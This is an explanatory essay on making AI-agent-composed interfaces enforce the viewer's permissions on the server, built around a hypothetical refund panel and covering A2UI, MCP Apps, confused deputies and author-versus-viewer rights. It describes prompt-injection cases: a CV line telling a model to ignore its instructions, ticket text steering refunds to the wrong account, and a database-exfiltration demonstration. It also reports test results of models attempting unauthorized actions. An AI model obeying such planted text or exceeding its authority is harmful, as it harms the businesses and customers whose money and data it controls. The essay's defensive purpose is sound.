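# Binding Agent-Composed Interfaces to Their Viewers' Permissions

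## What does it mean to bind an agent-composed interface to its viewer?

An agent-composed interface is a form, dashboard or small application whose layout, queries or actions came from an AI agent (a language model that can call software tools) rather than from a developer who wrote them in advance. For example, a support manager might ask an agent for a refund screen and get one with a search box, an amount field and a button that sends the money. Binding such an interface to its viewer means setting up the servers behind it so that a person can do through it only what they could do directly. The *viewer* is the signed-in person using the interface when it requests an action. The *author* is the person who asked for the interface or published it to others. The *composing agent* is the AI system that produced the interface, possibly weeks before the viewer uses it.

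Agents compose interfaces in roughly four ways, three of which Google Cloud's developer explainer *What is Generative UI?* describes. The agent may select from a fixed library of components that developers built by hand. It may emit a declarative description, a structured list of cards, fields and buttons that the client software draws with its own components, as in Google's A2UI format. It may supply the HTML and script of a page for the browser to run. MCP Apps, an extension that lets an agent's tools return interactive screens, also delivers HTML. Fourth, the agent may write a whole application that persists and changes as the work goes on. *Software as Content* (Xie and Xie, 2026) proposes a version in which the agent also acts as the back end, so pressing a button runs the agent again.

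*Generative UI* (2026) divides interfaces differently, separating "Templated UI", where the model fills in predefined widgets, from the generation of a complete product from end to end. *ABRA* (2026) notes that in generated pages and applications, the code fixes what a manipulation means, and changing the meaning requires generating the code again. The agent may therefore decide what a button does before anyone knows who will press it. Still, in all four kinds, a click that changes anything eventually becomes a request to a server, such as a request to refund a certain amount on a particular order. The server can receive the same request whether the agent picked the button from a catalogue or wrote every line of the page, so a rule about requests can cover all four kinds.

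At a hypothetical retailer, Lena, who runs customer support, asks an agent to build a refund panel and shares it with Priya in support and Daniel in finance. The company's payment system already has a refund limit for each of the three. An administrator has also given the panel its own limit, since an app can be a *principal* (any person, agent or service whose authority a system can represent, limit and record).

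| Principal | Part in the example | Refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | Author of the panel | $1,000 |
| Priya | Viewer, in support | $100, in her own region only |
| Daniel | Viewer, in finance | $5,000, anywhere |
| The refund panel | App | $500 |

A developer could make any one of these limits apply to Priya's click, and the panel would look the same to her in each case.

### The guarantee

A bound interface satisfies one conditional statement:

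> If an action executes at time *t* in viewer *u*'s session, then *u* held permission for that action on that object at *t*.

In symbols, executed(*a*, *o*, *u*, *t*) implies permitted(*u*, *a*, *o*, *t*), where *a* is the action and *o* is the object. "Permitted" means permitted by the rules of the underlying system. Priya is permitted to issue a refund if she could have issued it from the payment system's own screens.

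The viewer, *u*, is the person whose permission counts; the author's and the agent's permissions don't affect whether the statement holds. The action *a* includes its details, because a refund of $40 and a refund of $4,000 are different actions even though one button issues both. For this reason, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent can see from deciding whether a particular call, with its particular amount and destination, may go ahead. Checking types and formats is not enough for the second decision, since an attacker's account number is as well formed as anyone else's. The time *t* is the moment of execution, so if Priya moves to another region at noon, a panel she opened at eleven must follow her new permissions that afternoon.

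The implication runs only one way, so a panel that refused every request would satisfy it and still be useless. Whether the panel lets people do their jobs therefore needs a separate test. The panel can also add further restrictions, such as its own limit, because refusing more requests never breaks the guarantee.

For the same reason, the guarantee limits what can happen but does not show that anybody wanted the action. Suppose Priya means to refund one customer $60, but the agent made a mistake when writing the panel, and it sends the $60 to another customer in her region. She had permission for that refund, so the guarantee holds even though the money went to the wrong person. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate property called action alignment, which requires each individual action to serve the task the user set. In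 its example, a cooking assistant asked only to suggest recipes queries the user's medical records. The agent may be able to run that query, but the query does not serve the task.

The weaker property is worth settling for because a server can decide whether it holds. A well-built system can look up who is asking, for what, on which object, and under what current rules. Deciding whether an action serves a purpose requires something that can infer the purpose from a person's request and compare the action with it. Siu and colleagues represent this with oracle functions, ideal specifications of the information a defence would need, and say that approximating them accurately remains an open problem. The guarantee covers the part that ordinary software can enforce without judging meaning.

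### Two principles from 1975

The idea is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles for systems that many people share, and two of them matter most here.

*Complete mediation* is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder regard it as the primary underpinning of a protection system and draw two consequences from it. First, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is why the guarantee includes *u*. Second, designers should be sceptical of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update every remembered result when someone's authority changes. This is why the guarantee includes *t*.

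They also noticed a drawback to checking at the moment of execution. Suppose an owner withdraws a user's access to a file while the user has it open. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may wreck the work in progress. The guarantee requires cutting the user off, so if Priya's manager removes her refund permission while she is halfway through a queue, the next refund fails.

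*Least privilege* is the rule that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job needs. For Saltzer and Schroeder, its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Least privilege is stricter than the binding guarantee, which keeps a panel within its viewer's permissions but doesn't narrow those permissions to the task. Daniel may refund $5,000 anywhere, and a panel bound to him may let him do that even if this afternoon's work is only a list of small refunds in a single region.

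A third principle from their list, fail-safe defaults, matters more for composed interfaces than for ordinary ones. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system start from no access and list the conditions under which it grants some. A mistake in such a list tends to refuse a legitimate request, and somebody complains. A mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and in normal use nobody notices. An agent can put together an action that no administrator thought of when writing the rules, and under a fail-safe default that action does not run. (Saltzer and Schroeder offer all eight principles as warnings and not as absolute rules.)

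In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply complete mediation to agents. They propose checking each tool call at the point of use, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start that it then uses as it likes. They treat the model's output as something for the authorization system to examine, never as the decision. They acknowledge that no individual principle in their review is new.

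### Hardy's compiler

A server that checks every request can still be unsafe. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes one way this can happen. Hardy had seen it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and changed some inessential details in the telling.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler held the license, and the debugging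 output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system allowed the damaging request after checking the compiler's permission to write to BILL, not the user's. It mediated every access but attributed this one to the wrong source, which is the failure that the first of Saltzer and Schroeder's consequences warns about.

The compiler used *ambient authority*, which is permission a program can use just by naming an object, without presenting a specific grant. It had authority from two sources, its license and the person who ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy calls such a program a *confused deputy*, meaning a program that has real permissions and is led to use them for someone who lacks them.

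The obvious fixes work poorly. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, but some people had a legitimate reason to send output there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would hold more. Hardy points out that the code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added the license. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name an object and permit stated operations on it. With capabilities, the user would have had to hand over the right to write the file along with the file itself.

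*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the pattern to four conditions. Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (*o*, *r*) a right *r* over an object *o*. A confused deputy occurs when:

1. U does not hold (*o*, *r*);
2. D does hold (*o*, *r*);
3. U sends D a request;
4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (*o*, *r*).

In this case, the viewer is U, and the refund panel with its server is D. If conditions 3 and 4 hold, the viewer clicks and the refund goes through. By the guarantee, the viewer had permission for that refund at that moment, which contradicts condition 1. A bound panel therefore cannot be a confused deputy for its own viewer. An unbound panel easily can. If its server holds one powerful payments key and uses it for whoever clicks, the panel is in the same position as the compiler.

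### When the deputy reads what strangers write

Siu and colleagues give a simple example involving an agent. An employee without access to the HR database asks the agent to show all salaries. The agent, which has access for administrative work, shows them. In this case the instruction comes from the user, but agents also take instructions from text they read, so their access can be misused that way too.

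*Prompt injection* occurs when an agent treats text in the content it reads as an instruction. David C's December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application for interview, and the model complies. People call this form indirect because the candidate never had access to the system and only wrote something that it would later process.

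The comparison in the post's title explains why a fix is hard to find. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that a language model can't be protected in the same way, because it only predicts what comes next in a run of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He therefore describes such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises relying on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

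Siu and colleagues narrow the definition of indirect prompt injection to cases where an instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action fails to serve the user's task. So if a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the line about baking at 350°F is not an injection, even though it comes from a stranger, and the agent should obey it. This seems right as a definition, but using it as a defence again requires servers to judge purpose, which they do badly.

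Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with planted text that presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60 per cent of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19 per cent, with individual models ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. These were attempts in a sandbox, not breaches, and the work is a preprint by one independent researcher, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Mellafe Zuvic also examined the published code of three kits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found controls over which tools an agent can see but no default check of the values in each call before it runs. In a demonstration on a mock merchant system, LangChain's ordinary code carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. A checker placed in front of the tool blocked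 the same call because the account was not on a list the operator had written. Injected text can change what the model proposes but not the list, provided that no part of the list ever came from a model.

The refund panel has the same exposure. The composing agent will probably read customer tickets, to learn what a refund involves or to fill in the fields, and anybody can write a ticket. In this case, U is a dishonest customer who has no right to issue refunds, and D is Priya's panel. The customer's ticket contains a hidden instruction, the agent puts $90 and the wrong account into the form, Priya clicks, and the refund goes out. All four conditions hold. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes cases of this type: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The guarantee holds too, because the session was Priya's and the payment system's rules allowed her to send that refund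 herself.

Binding thus prevents one confused deputy problem and limits the other. The dishonest customer cannot use Priya's click to exercise Lena's or Daniel's authority, but can still exploit Priya's own, which covers refunds of up to $100 within her region. David C relays a stricter rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who writes a ticket has no refund privileges, so an agent that reads tickets would have none either. The agent could still draw the panel and propose an amount, but the authority to pay would have to come from Priya when she clicks, relying on whatever the panel showed her.

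## Why is it not enough to hide or disable a control?

When Priya presses the refund button, a script in the page collects the values from the form, and her browser sends them to an address on the company's server. Programmers call an address that accepts one kind of request an *endpoint*. Without the technical headers, the request might contain:

```
POST /refunds
session = (token from Priya's sign-in)
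order   = 81542
amount  = 60
```

The server receives only this text, which doesn't show whether the page had a button, what its label was, or whether it was grey at the time. All major browsers include developer tools that list every request a page sends, and anyone can copy a request, edit it and send it again.

Suppose the composing agent knows that support staff may refund at most $100. It writes the panel so that the amount field stops at 100 and a second button, "Large refund", appears only for finance staff. Both are *render-time controls*, limits that take effect when the browser draws the interface. Suppose also that the panel is unbound, so its server issues refunds for whoever clicks. Priya's panel looks right, but she can still copy her last request, change the amount from 60 to 400 and send it, and the customer receives $400. If every viewer downloads the same script, Priya's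 copy also contains the address behind the "Large refund" button, and it works when she calls it.

Disabling a button gives no more protection than hiding it, because a viewer can delete the button's "disabled" attribute in the browser's developer tools and then press the button. If the server looked up Priya's limit when the request arrived, it would refuse the $400 regardless of what her page had displayed.

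This matters even if Priya is honest, because other things can send requests in her name, such as a browser extension or a script that somebody slipped into the page. The agent itself may also have the refund operation as one of its tools, in which case it can issue a refund from the conversation even when there is no refund button on Priya's screen.

### Another customer's order

Suppose a developer adds a server check that the session is valid, the person works in support and the amount is no more than $100. Priya changes the order number in her request from 81542 to 81543, which belongs to a customer in another region. The request passes all three tests and the refund goes out, although her permission covers only her own region.

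Security engineers call this flaw *broken object-level authorization* or, in older usage, insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The server acts on whichever object is identified in the request without checking the requester's rights over that object. In terms of the guarantee, permitted(*u*, *a*, *o*, *t*), the server checks the viewer and the action but not the object, *o*. The same omission affects reading. If the panel fetches a customer's record by number, changing the number may return another customer's address and purchase history.

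The flaw is easy to miss in testing because Lena tries the panel on orders she is entitled to handle, and all of them work. It is even easier to miss if the panel lists only the orders in each viewer's region, but that list is just another render-time control if the endpoint behind it accepts any order number. Long random identifiers are worth having because they make guessing harder, but they don't replace a permission check on the endpoint. Order numbers appear in emails, tickets and exported spreadsheets, and a number that Priya learned legitimately in March would still work without that check after she changes region in April.

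In a hand-written application, a wrong identifier usually means that someone has tampered with a request. An agent-composed interface can produce one in ordinary use, because the agent may write the order number into the button. The agent could copy that number from the wrong ticket, or from a line that a dishonest customer planted in the right ticket. Priya would then request somebody else's order just by clicking a button that looked normal.

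### What A2UI restricts

Formats designed for agent-composed interfaces limit what an agent can place on a screen, and a developer could easily mistake those limits for permission checks. A2UI is the stricter of the two main formats. Before A2UI, according to Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025), an application displaying a remote agent's interface generally had to accept HTML or script from the agent and isolate it in a frame. An A2UI agent instead sends its list of components as data. The client application keeps a catalog of components that its developers have approved, such as Card, Button and TextField, and the agent can request only those.

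This stops attacks that depend on running a script in the client. If a hidden instruction in a ticket causes the composing agent to add a script that copies customer names to an outside address, the script never runs, because the client has no component that runs scripts. The protection depends on which components the catalog contains. Google's later guide to combining A2UI with MCP Apps describes a custom component that takes the full code of a small web application as an input and runs it in an isolated frame. A company that adds such a component allows code to run again and depends on the frame to contain it.

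The same guide includes sample code for handling a button click. The handler takes an action name and a set of arguments from the event and passes both straight to a tool on the server. Both can come from the agent's description of the button, so an approved Button can specify the refund tool, an order from another region and an amount of $400, and still conform to the catalog. The code is a simplified illustration, and Google does not present it as an access-control design. But if a developer copied it, whatever the agent wrote would reach the server's tools with no checks except those each tool performs itself.

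Switching catalogs by user comes closer to binding. Google's *A2UI v0.9* (2026) introduced an agent development kit that can switch catalogs while the system is running "to match specific user permissions or device constraints". At the retailer, the catalog for Daniel's sessions could include a bulk-refund form that the catalog for Priya's sessions omits. If the agent tried to give Priya the form, validation against her catalog would reject it.

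This control is good but coarse. Priya and Daniel both need the ordinary refund form, so it appears in both catalogs, and the difference between them (her region and her $100 limit) concerns values that a viewer enters later. The validation also runs in only one direction. In Google's example, the kit parses and validates the model's output on its way to the client, but the catalog doesn't check the separate request that comes back when Priya clicks, possibly hours later. Version 0.9 adds client-side functions, which Google recommends for validating input. They can catch a mistyped amount at once, but a viewer can bypass them because they run on the viewer's machine.

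### What MCP Apps restricts

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Its Apps extension accepts HTML and scripts and confines them. The protocol's *MCP Apps* page lists the version dated 26 January 2026 as the stable specification.

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* describes three parties. The *server* offers tools and supplies the page, the *host* is the chat application, and the *view* is the page running inside the host. When Priya clicks, the view sends the host a `tools/call` message with a tool's name and arguments. The host forwards the call to the server and returns the result. The language model does not have to approve any of these steps. OpenAI's *Reference* for building ChatGPT apps describes the same message as a way to call a tool directly from the interface.

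The view runs in a *sandboxed iframe*, a page within a page that the browser keeps apart from its surroundings. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the view cannot read the host's cookies or stored data, change the host's page, run scripts in it or redirect it. The browser also blocks all external connections unless the server declares which outside domains the view needs. If an injected script gets into Priya's panel, it can't take over her chat session or send customer data to an undeclared site.

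The server writes the list of domains, so a hostile server can add its own domains. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), the text of the specification, therefore recommends that hosts warn users when a view requests outside access. The more basic limit is that `tools/call` has to stay open or the panel would be useless, and a refund request leaves the frame through that channel whether or not Priya is entitled to make it.

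As a second protection, servers must register each page in advance as a template, and the data arrives separately when a tool runs. This lets the host inspect a page before anyone uses it. Salomon and colleagues suggest that hosts record a hash, a short fingerprint of the page's contents, and use it to allow or block pages they have already seen. They also considered letting tools return pages along with their results, which would be more convenient for server developers, but put it off partly because it would complicate review.

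Review of this kind can catch a page that contains an obviously malicious script. It can't determine whether Priya may refund order 81543, because the template is the same for every viewer and the order number comes later. It is also poorly suited to interfaces that an agent composes on the spot. One of Google's patterns for combining the two formats places an A2UI renderer inside an MCP App, so the reviewer sees a page with an empty area, and the buttons arrive later as data from a tool call.

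The third control is a tool's *visibility* setting, whose name sounds the most like authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Class McpUiToolVisibility* describes it as specifying which principals can invoke the tool. Its two values are "model" and "app", and a tool with no setting is open to both. Hosts must refuse a view's call to any tool whose visibility doesn't include "app", and a view can call only the tools of the server that supplied it. In July 2026 OpenAI deprecated its older setting in favour of this one, because the older one could hide a tool from the model without making clear whether the app could use it.

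This setting is useful for the refund panel. If the retailer marks the refund tool as "app" only, the host leaves it off the agent's list, so an instruction hidden in a ticket cannot make the agent issue a refund directly from the conversation, as it could under the default setting. But neither value refers to a person. Priya and Daniel both reach the tool through the panel, so both count as "app" and get identical access. The setting also relies on the host to enforce it. If the server accepts connections from other client software, it can receive the same call, unfiltered, from a program that Priya wrote herself.

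The remaining two protections are records and consent. Messages between view and host follow a structured format that hosts can log, and Salomon and colleagues recommend logging every call that a view makes. A log helps an investigator find out what the panel sent, but only after the money has gone. The Model Context Protocol (2026) launch announcement states that hosts "can require explicit approval" for calls that come from an interface, but they don't have to. A script in the view can send `tools/call` without any click, and the host receives the same message either way, so a prompt adds a check on whether the user wants the call. However, Priya is the user who answers the prompt. Her approval shows at most that she wants the refund, and she can't grant herself a permission that the company has not given her.

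The threat that the designers had in mind helps explain the gap. When the Model Context Protocol project proposed the extension in November 2025, it described these layers as a defence against malicious servers. They protect a person and a chat application from a page that someone else supplied. Binding works in the opposite direction and has to protect the company's records from requests that come out of the page. SEP-1865 does list unauthorized tool execution by a view among its threats, but a host can counter it only with the information it has. A general-purpose chat application has the names of tools, but it has no record of which region order 81543 belongs to, or that Priya moved teams at noon. The retailer's systems hold those facts, so the decision has to happen there. The charter of the Model Context Protocol working group for MCP Apps divides the work similarly. The group is responsible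 for sandboxing, permissions and the auditability of actions that start in an interface, and leaves individual apps to their developers.

### What surveys of AI-built apps have found

When an agent writes the whole application, it is also responsible for the server's checks and may omit them. Two security companies have looked at such applications, often called "vibe-coded" because their makers describe what they want and leave the code to a model.

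Wiz, which sells cloud-security software, examined applications from several such platforms, particularly Lovable, and reported four recurring faults. The first, an extreme case of a render-time control, was that some applications checked the password in the browser. In one anonymised example, the script compared what the visitor typed with a password written in the script itself, and on a match it stored the word "authenticated" in the browser. A visitor could read the password in the code, or skip the login form and store the word by hand.

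Another fault concerned databases that the browser queries directly, without going through a server run by the developer. Many of these applications use Supabase, a hosted database service. Its protection depends on row-level security, which is a set of database rules that determine whether the current user may read or change each row. Wiz found that developers often wrote rules that were too permissive, or never turned them on for sensitive tables. Its researchers built a simple scanner to find such cases, which took the public access key from an application's script, retrieved a list of tables and requested up to five rows from each. One company's game exposed the personal details and IP addresses of all its users this way. Hiding or disabling controls on the game's screens could not have prevented this, because the scanner queried the database without opening those screens.

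Wiz also found secret keys for paid services in code that every visitor downloads, and internal tools on the public internet with no login. It found these tools by searching for Lovable's domain name and other identifying strings. The examples include code and are convincing evidence that these faults occur in real applications.

The headline figure is much harder to use. Wiz's title describes one in five organizations as "exposed to systemic risks", but the body of the post may mean only that one in five build on these platforms and thereby expose themselves. Wiz doesn't give the number of organizations or applications or explain how it chose them. One in five is therefore not a rate of flawed apps. The post also ends by showing Wiz's customers how to find Lovable applications with its product, and Lovable worked with Wiz on the recommended fixes, so neither company is disinterested.

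The second, more detailed analysis comes from Xint, a platform that the security company Theori sells for automated penetration testing, in which software attacks an application to find its weaknesses. Xint published the analysis itself, and SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reports its method and results. Xint tested three applications. An AI system built two new ones, the first from a careful specification and the second from a casual request. The third was Gnuboard7, an established web application that Xint moved to a modern framework and asked the AI to harden against attack. Xint's tool then scanned each application for 30 minutes, examining both the source code and the running program.

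It reported 434 exploitable flaws. The largest group, 93, were missing limits on how much a user can consume, which lets an attacker overload the server or run up its costs. Authorization flaws, including insecure direct object references, came second with 88. The split between the new applications and the large existing one is the most relevant result here.

| | New applications | Gnuboard7 after AI changes |
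|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 196 | 238 |
| Share involving object references | 11% | 28% |
| Approximate number (calculated from the rows above) | 22 | 67 |

The two calculated numbers add up to about 88, so the shares seem to cover the whole authorization group. Around three-quarters of that group therefore came from a single application. Xint concludes that fine-grained authorization holds up in small applications and fails as they grow. There is a plausible reason for this. An application needs only one login system, but it needs an object check at every endpoint that handles somebody's data, and each new endpoint is another chance to forget. If an agent omitted the check at 2 per cent of endpoints, independently each time, an application with 10 endpoints would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one gap, and an application with 100 would have an 87 per cent chance. (The 2 per cent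 is an invented figure, only there to show how the risk accumulates.)

Xint's data can't separate this explanation from others. Gnuboard7 was larger than the new applications, but it also began as existing software and went through a migration before receiving AI changes. With only one large application in the comparison, any of these could account for the difference. Xint also relied on a tool it sells to label flaws "exploitable", and SecurityWeek gives no false-alarm rate.

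Xint had expected to find many injection flaws and many object-level authorization flaws. It found hardly any injection flaws, and authorization flaws, though the second-largest group, were far less common than it had expected. Xint takes this as a sign that AI developers have improved in both areas. These lower-than-expected counts deserve more weight than the total of 434, because a company that sells testing has little reason to play down the flaws it finds.

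Neither study compared its applications with similar ones written by people. Xint could have done so by scanning both the original Gnuboard7 and the changed version, but SecurityWeek reports no count for the original. The studies therefore don't show that agents forget object checks more often than human programmers, who were making this mistake long before agents wrote code. They do support the narrower point that an organization can't assume an AI-built application has these checks just because its screens behave correctly.

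### What render-time controls are good for

A server that checks every request could work behind a page with no render-time controls, but the page would be frustrating to use. Priya would see buttons that always fail, and she would find out that she can't issue a refund only after filling in a long form. A limit on the amount field also catches mistakes that a permission check would miss. If she types $90 when she means $9, the server will accept it, because she may refund $90. A panel that caps the refund at the order's $12 total can stop her before the request leaves her browser.

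These conveniences work best when the page uses the rules that the server enforces. The panel can fetch Priya's permissions for this order from the server and draw its buttons to match. If the agent writes its own copy of the rules into the page, the copy will eventually differ from the server's rules, and Priya will lose a button she needs or see one that fails. In both cases the server still checks the request when it arrives, since the permissions shown on the page may be out of date.

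The sandbox and the component catalog stop leaks that the server cannot. Suppose the panel legitimately shows Priya a list of customers, and a script in the page copies their names to an outside address. The retailer's server has already sent her the names and receives no request when the script copies them, so it cannot block the transfer. The sandbox blocks it by closing the network inside the frame, and the catalog's format carries no code, so the script cannot run.

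Without that isolation, a generated script could also use Priya's session to request a $95 refund on one order after another in her region. Every request would carry her valid sign-in and stay within her limit, so a server that checked only her permissions would approve them all.

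## Whose permissions should the interface run with?

When Priya requests a $60 refund, the server has to check the request against somebody's permissions. Suppose the panel's server signs in to the payment system with Lena's account, because Lena published the panel. The payment system approves the refund, but it would also approve one for $900, because Lena may refund up to $1,000. Priya can therefore refund up to ten times her proper limit, even though every request is checked on the server.

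The panel could run with the permissions of its author, its viewer, or a *service identity*, which is an account that belongs to software rather than a person. It could also run with only the permissions the viewer and the app both hold.

Operating systems and databases have offered a similar choice for decades. On Unix, a program normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, but a *setuid* program runs with those of the account that owns the program file. Ordinary users can't write to the system's password file, but they can change their own passwords by running a setuid program that belongs to the administrator and whose code changes only the entry of the user who ran it. SQL databases make the same distinction for stored procedures, which are programs kept inside the database. A procedure with *definer's rights* uses its owner's permissions, and one with *invoker's rights*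 uses the caller's. Oracle's database uses definer's rights by default, according to Oracle's *Managing Security for Definer's Rights and Invoker's Rights*. The choice can also change which data a command refers to. In Oracle's example, a user named bixby writes a procedure that reads a table called cust_records. With definer's rights, the procedure looks for bixby's table, and with invoker's rights it looks for the caller's table of the same name.

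### The author's rights

Several tools for building internal apps use the author's rights by default. The best argument for this is that authors can share part of a data source without giving anyone the source itself. AppSheet, Google's tool for making apps without programming, calls this mode "as app creator". According to Google's *Set access mode as app creator or app user*, most authors choose it because it lets them keep direct access to the spreadsheet to themselves. The alternative, "as app user", requires every user to have direct access to the spreadsheet and its folder. A colleague who needs only one column could then open the whole file outside the app.

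Datadog, which sells monitoring software and an app builder, uses the same default for a different reason, to protect viewers from app authors. According to Datadog's *Access and Authentication*, a published app runs with its author's identity, which simplifies sharing and prevents the app from performing sensitive operations with the identity of whoever opens it.

An interface that runs with its author's permissions can give viewers access to data they have no permission to use. Google warns AppSheet authors that the people they invite may be able to view and update a connected data source even if they have no permission for it. Snowflake, a cloud data platform, gives the example of a developer whose role can read a payroll table and whose app runs its queries with that role. When a user with no payroll access opens the app, it displays payroll rows, without any attack or malfunction.

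Running an interface with its author's rights can also bypass an organization's rules about who may pass on a permission. In a SQL database, a user who can read a table cannot necessarily grant that access to others. But in Snowflake, a shared app built with Streamlit, a framework for small data apps, can by default use every privilege of its owner's role, including those the owner has no right to grant. Lena could therefore let others use a permission that her administrator deliberately made non-transferable.

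The argument about sharing only part of a source also depends on the app's code. If a developer put one fixed query on the server, viewers get what that query returns. If an agent wrote the query too broadly, or the server accepts whatever query the page sends, viewers may get anything the author could get. Microsoft (2026) lists author authentication among ten common agent misconfigurations and notes that makers often turn it on for convenience while testing, then publish the agent unchanged. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, tools use the end user's credentials by default, and makers who switch to their own get a warning.

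Software bugs can also do more damage when a server stores an author's credentials. Looker Studio, Google's dashboard tool, lets a report fetch data with either its owner's credentials or its viewer's. In 2025 the security company Tenable reported nine flaws in it to Google. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Zero-Click Cross-Tenant SQL Injection Vulnerability Through Stored Credentials* (2025) describes one that involved copied reports. A person with view-only access could copy a report, and the copy kept the original owner's stored database credentials. Because that person owned the copy, they could then run new queries on the database, including ones that deleted data. Google has fixed all nine flaws, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited them. The copying flaw could do so much damage only because the owner's credentials were stored, though it doesn't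 prove that an author's rights always leak, since Google never intended copies to work this way.

### The viewer's rights

If the panel runs with the viewer's rights, it submits Priya's refund request to the payment system under her account, and a request for $400 fails. This satisfies the binding guarantee directly.

Ayende argues in *AI Agents Security* that a company should treat an agent as an untrusted outsider with the same access as the user it represents, even if the company built the agent. If a customer tricks a shop's agent into looking up a neighbour's orders, the lookup should fail even if the model doesn't notice the trick, just as it would if the customer edited the user number in a web address.

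An app that runs with the viewer's rights also doesn't need its own copy of the access rules that administrators have already written for the company's data. On Databricks, another data platform, row filters and column masks, including any later changes to them, apply automatically to queries that an app makes for its user. Audit records can also be more specific. In AppSheet's "as app user" mode, a Google Drive file's audit history records the person who made each change, whereas in the default mode AppSheet accesses the file as the app's creator.

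The opposite risk is that the author's code can use the viewer's permissions. Snowflake warns that an app with full caller's rights (its name for viewer's rights) can do things that its developer could not. If a highly privileged user opens it, the app could copy data to an outside location, drop tables or grant privileges to other people. Snowflake adds that this applies to anyone with elevated access, not just account administrators.

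The roles in Hardy's confused deputy problem are now reversed, since the author lacks the permission and uses the viewer's session to exercise it. The binding guarantee doesn't prevent this. If an administrator opens a dashboard and a script in it deletes a table, the guarantee still holds because the administrator was allowed to delete that table.

Agent-composed interfaces make this risk worse because the author may not know what the code does. Even if Lena is honest, a hidden instruction in a ticket the composing agent read could put a query in the panel that she never requested and could not run herself. The query would do nothing when she tested the panel but would work when an administrator opened it. Tenable also found attacks in this direction in Looker Studio. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover ‘LeakyLooker’ Vulnerabilities in Google Looker Studio* describes crafted reports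 that could run an attacker's queries with the credentials of the person who opened them.

Ayende claims that an agent with the user's rights can only cause damage that the user could also cause. A commenter replied that it can still cause damage the user *wouldn't* cause. Ayende accepted this but distinguished risk to the user from risk to the system. If a grandmother falls for a telephone scam and sends money to a stranger, that is not the bank's problem, but it would be if a bank teller fell for the same scam. The distinction is sensible for a shop whose users are its customers, but the refund panel's viewers are employees, like the teller, so a mistake made with Daniel's $5,000 limit costs the company money.

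### A service identity

Some work has no viewer. If the retailer wants an agent to prepare a refund report at three in the morning, there is no signed-in user whose permissions it could use. According to Microsoft's documentation, when administrators forbid the use of makers' credentials in Copilot Studio, each tool call needs a live user sign-in, and agents that start on a schedule or run in the background fail.

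A service identity solves this. Databricks automatically creates one for each app and recommends it for background tasks, logging and shared configuration. Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, with a named owner, a stated purpose and roles that cover only its tasks. If the agent misbehaves, an administrator can disable that identity without locking a person out of their account. Microsoft also argues that even with complete logs, an investigation can stall if nobody settled whether the agent was acting under its own identity, a user's or a mixture. A separate account makes the software's actions easier to find.

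The drawback is that everyone gets the same permissions. If the refund panel runs with its own $500 limit, Priya can refund $500, five times her limit, while Daniel loses most of his. Databricks acknowledges that an app using only its own identity cannot apply different rules to different users. A service identity can also have broad permissions. Datadog gives a new service account the role and permissions of the person who creates it. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, then grants it a broader role than the task needs so that it can fix the problems it finds. Few teams later reduce the role.

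A broad service credential can let an agent expose data to people who aren't allowed to read it. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a mid-2025 demonstration by researchers at General Analysis. A developer used a coding assistant that reached a Supabase database through a Model Context Protocol server. The assistant's credential bypassed every row-level security rule, and the data it read included customers' support tickets. An instruction hidden in a ticket could lead the assistant to copy secrets from a private table into that ticket's thread, where the customer who wrote the ticket could read them.

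Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak of this kind and that its MCP server does not bypass row-level security. It also acknowledged that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privilege. These statements are compatible because row-level security still applied to ordinary accounts but did not cover the account the assistant was using. Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings that told the model not to obey instructions in those results, and found that this reduced the risk but did not remove it.

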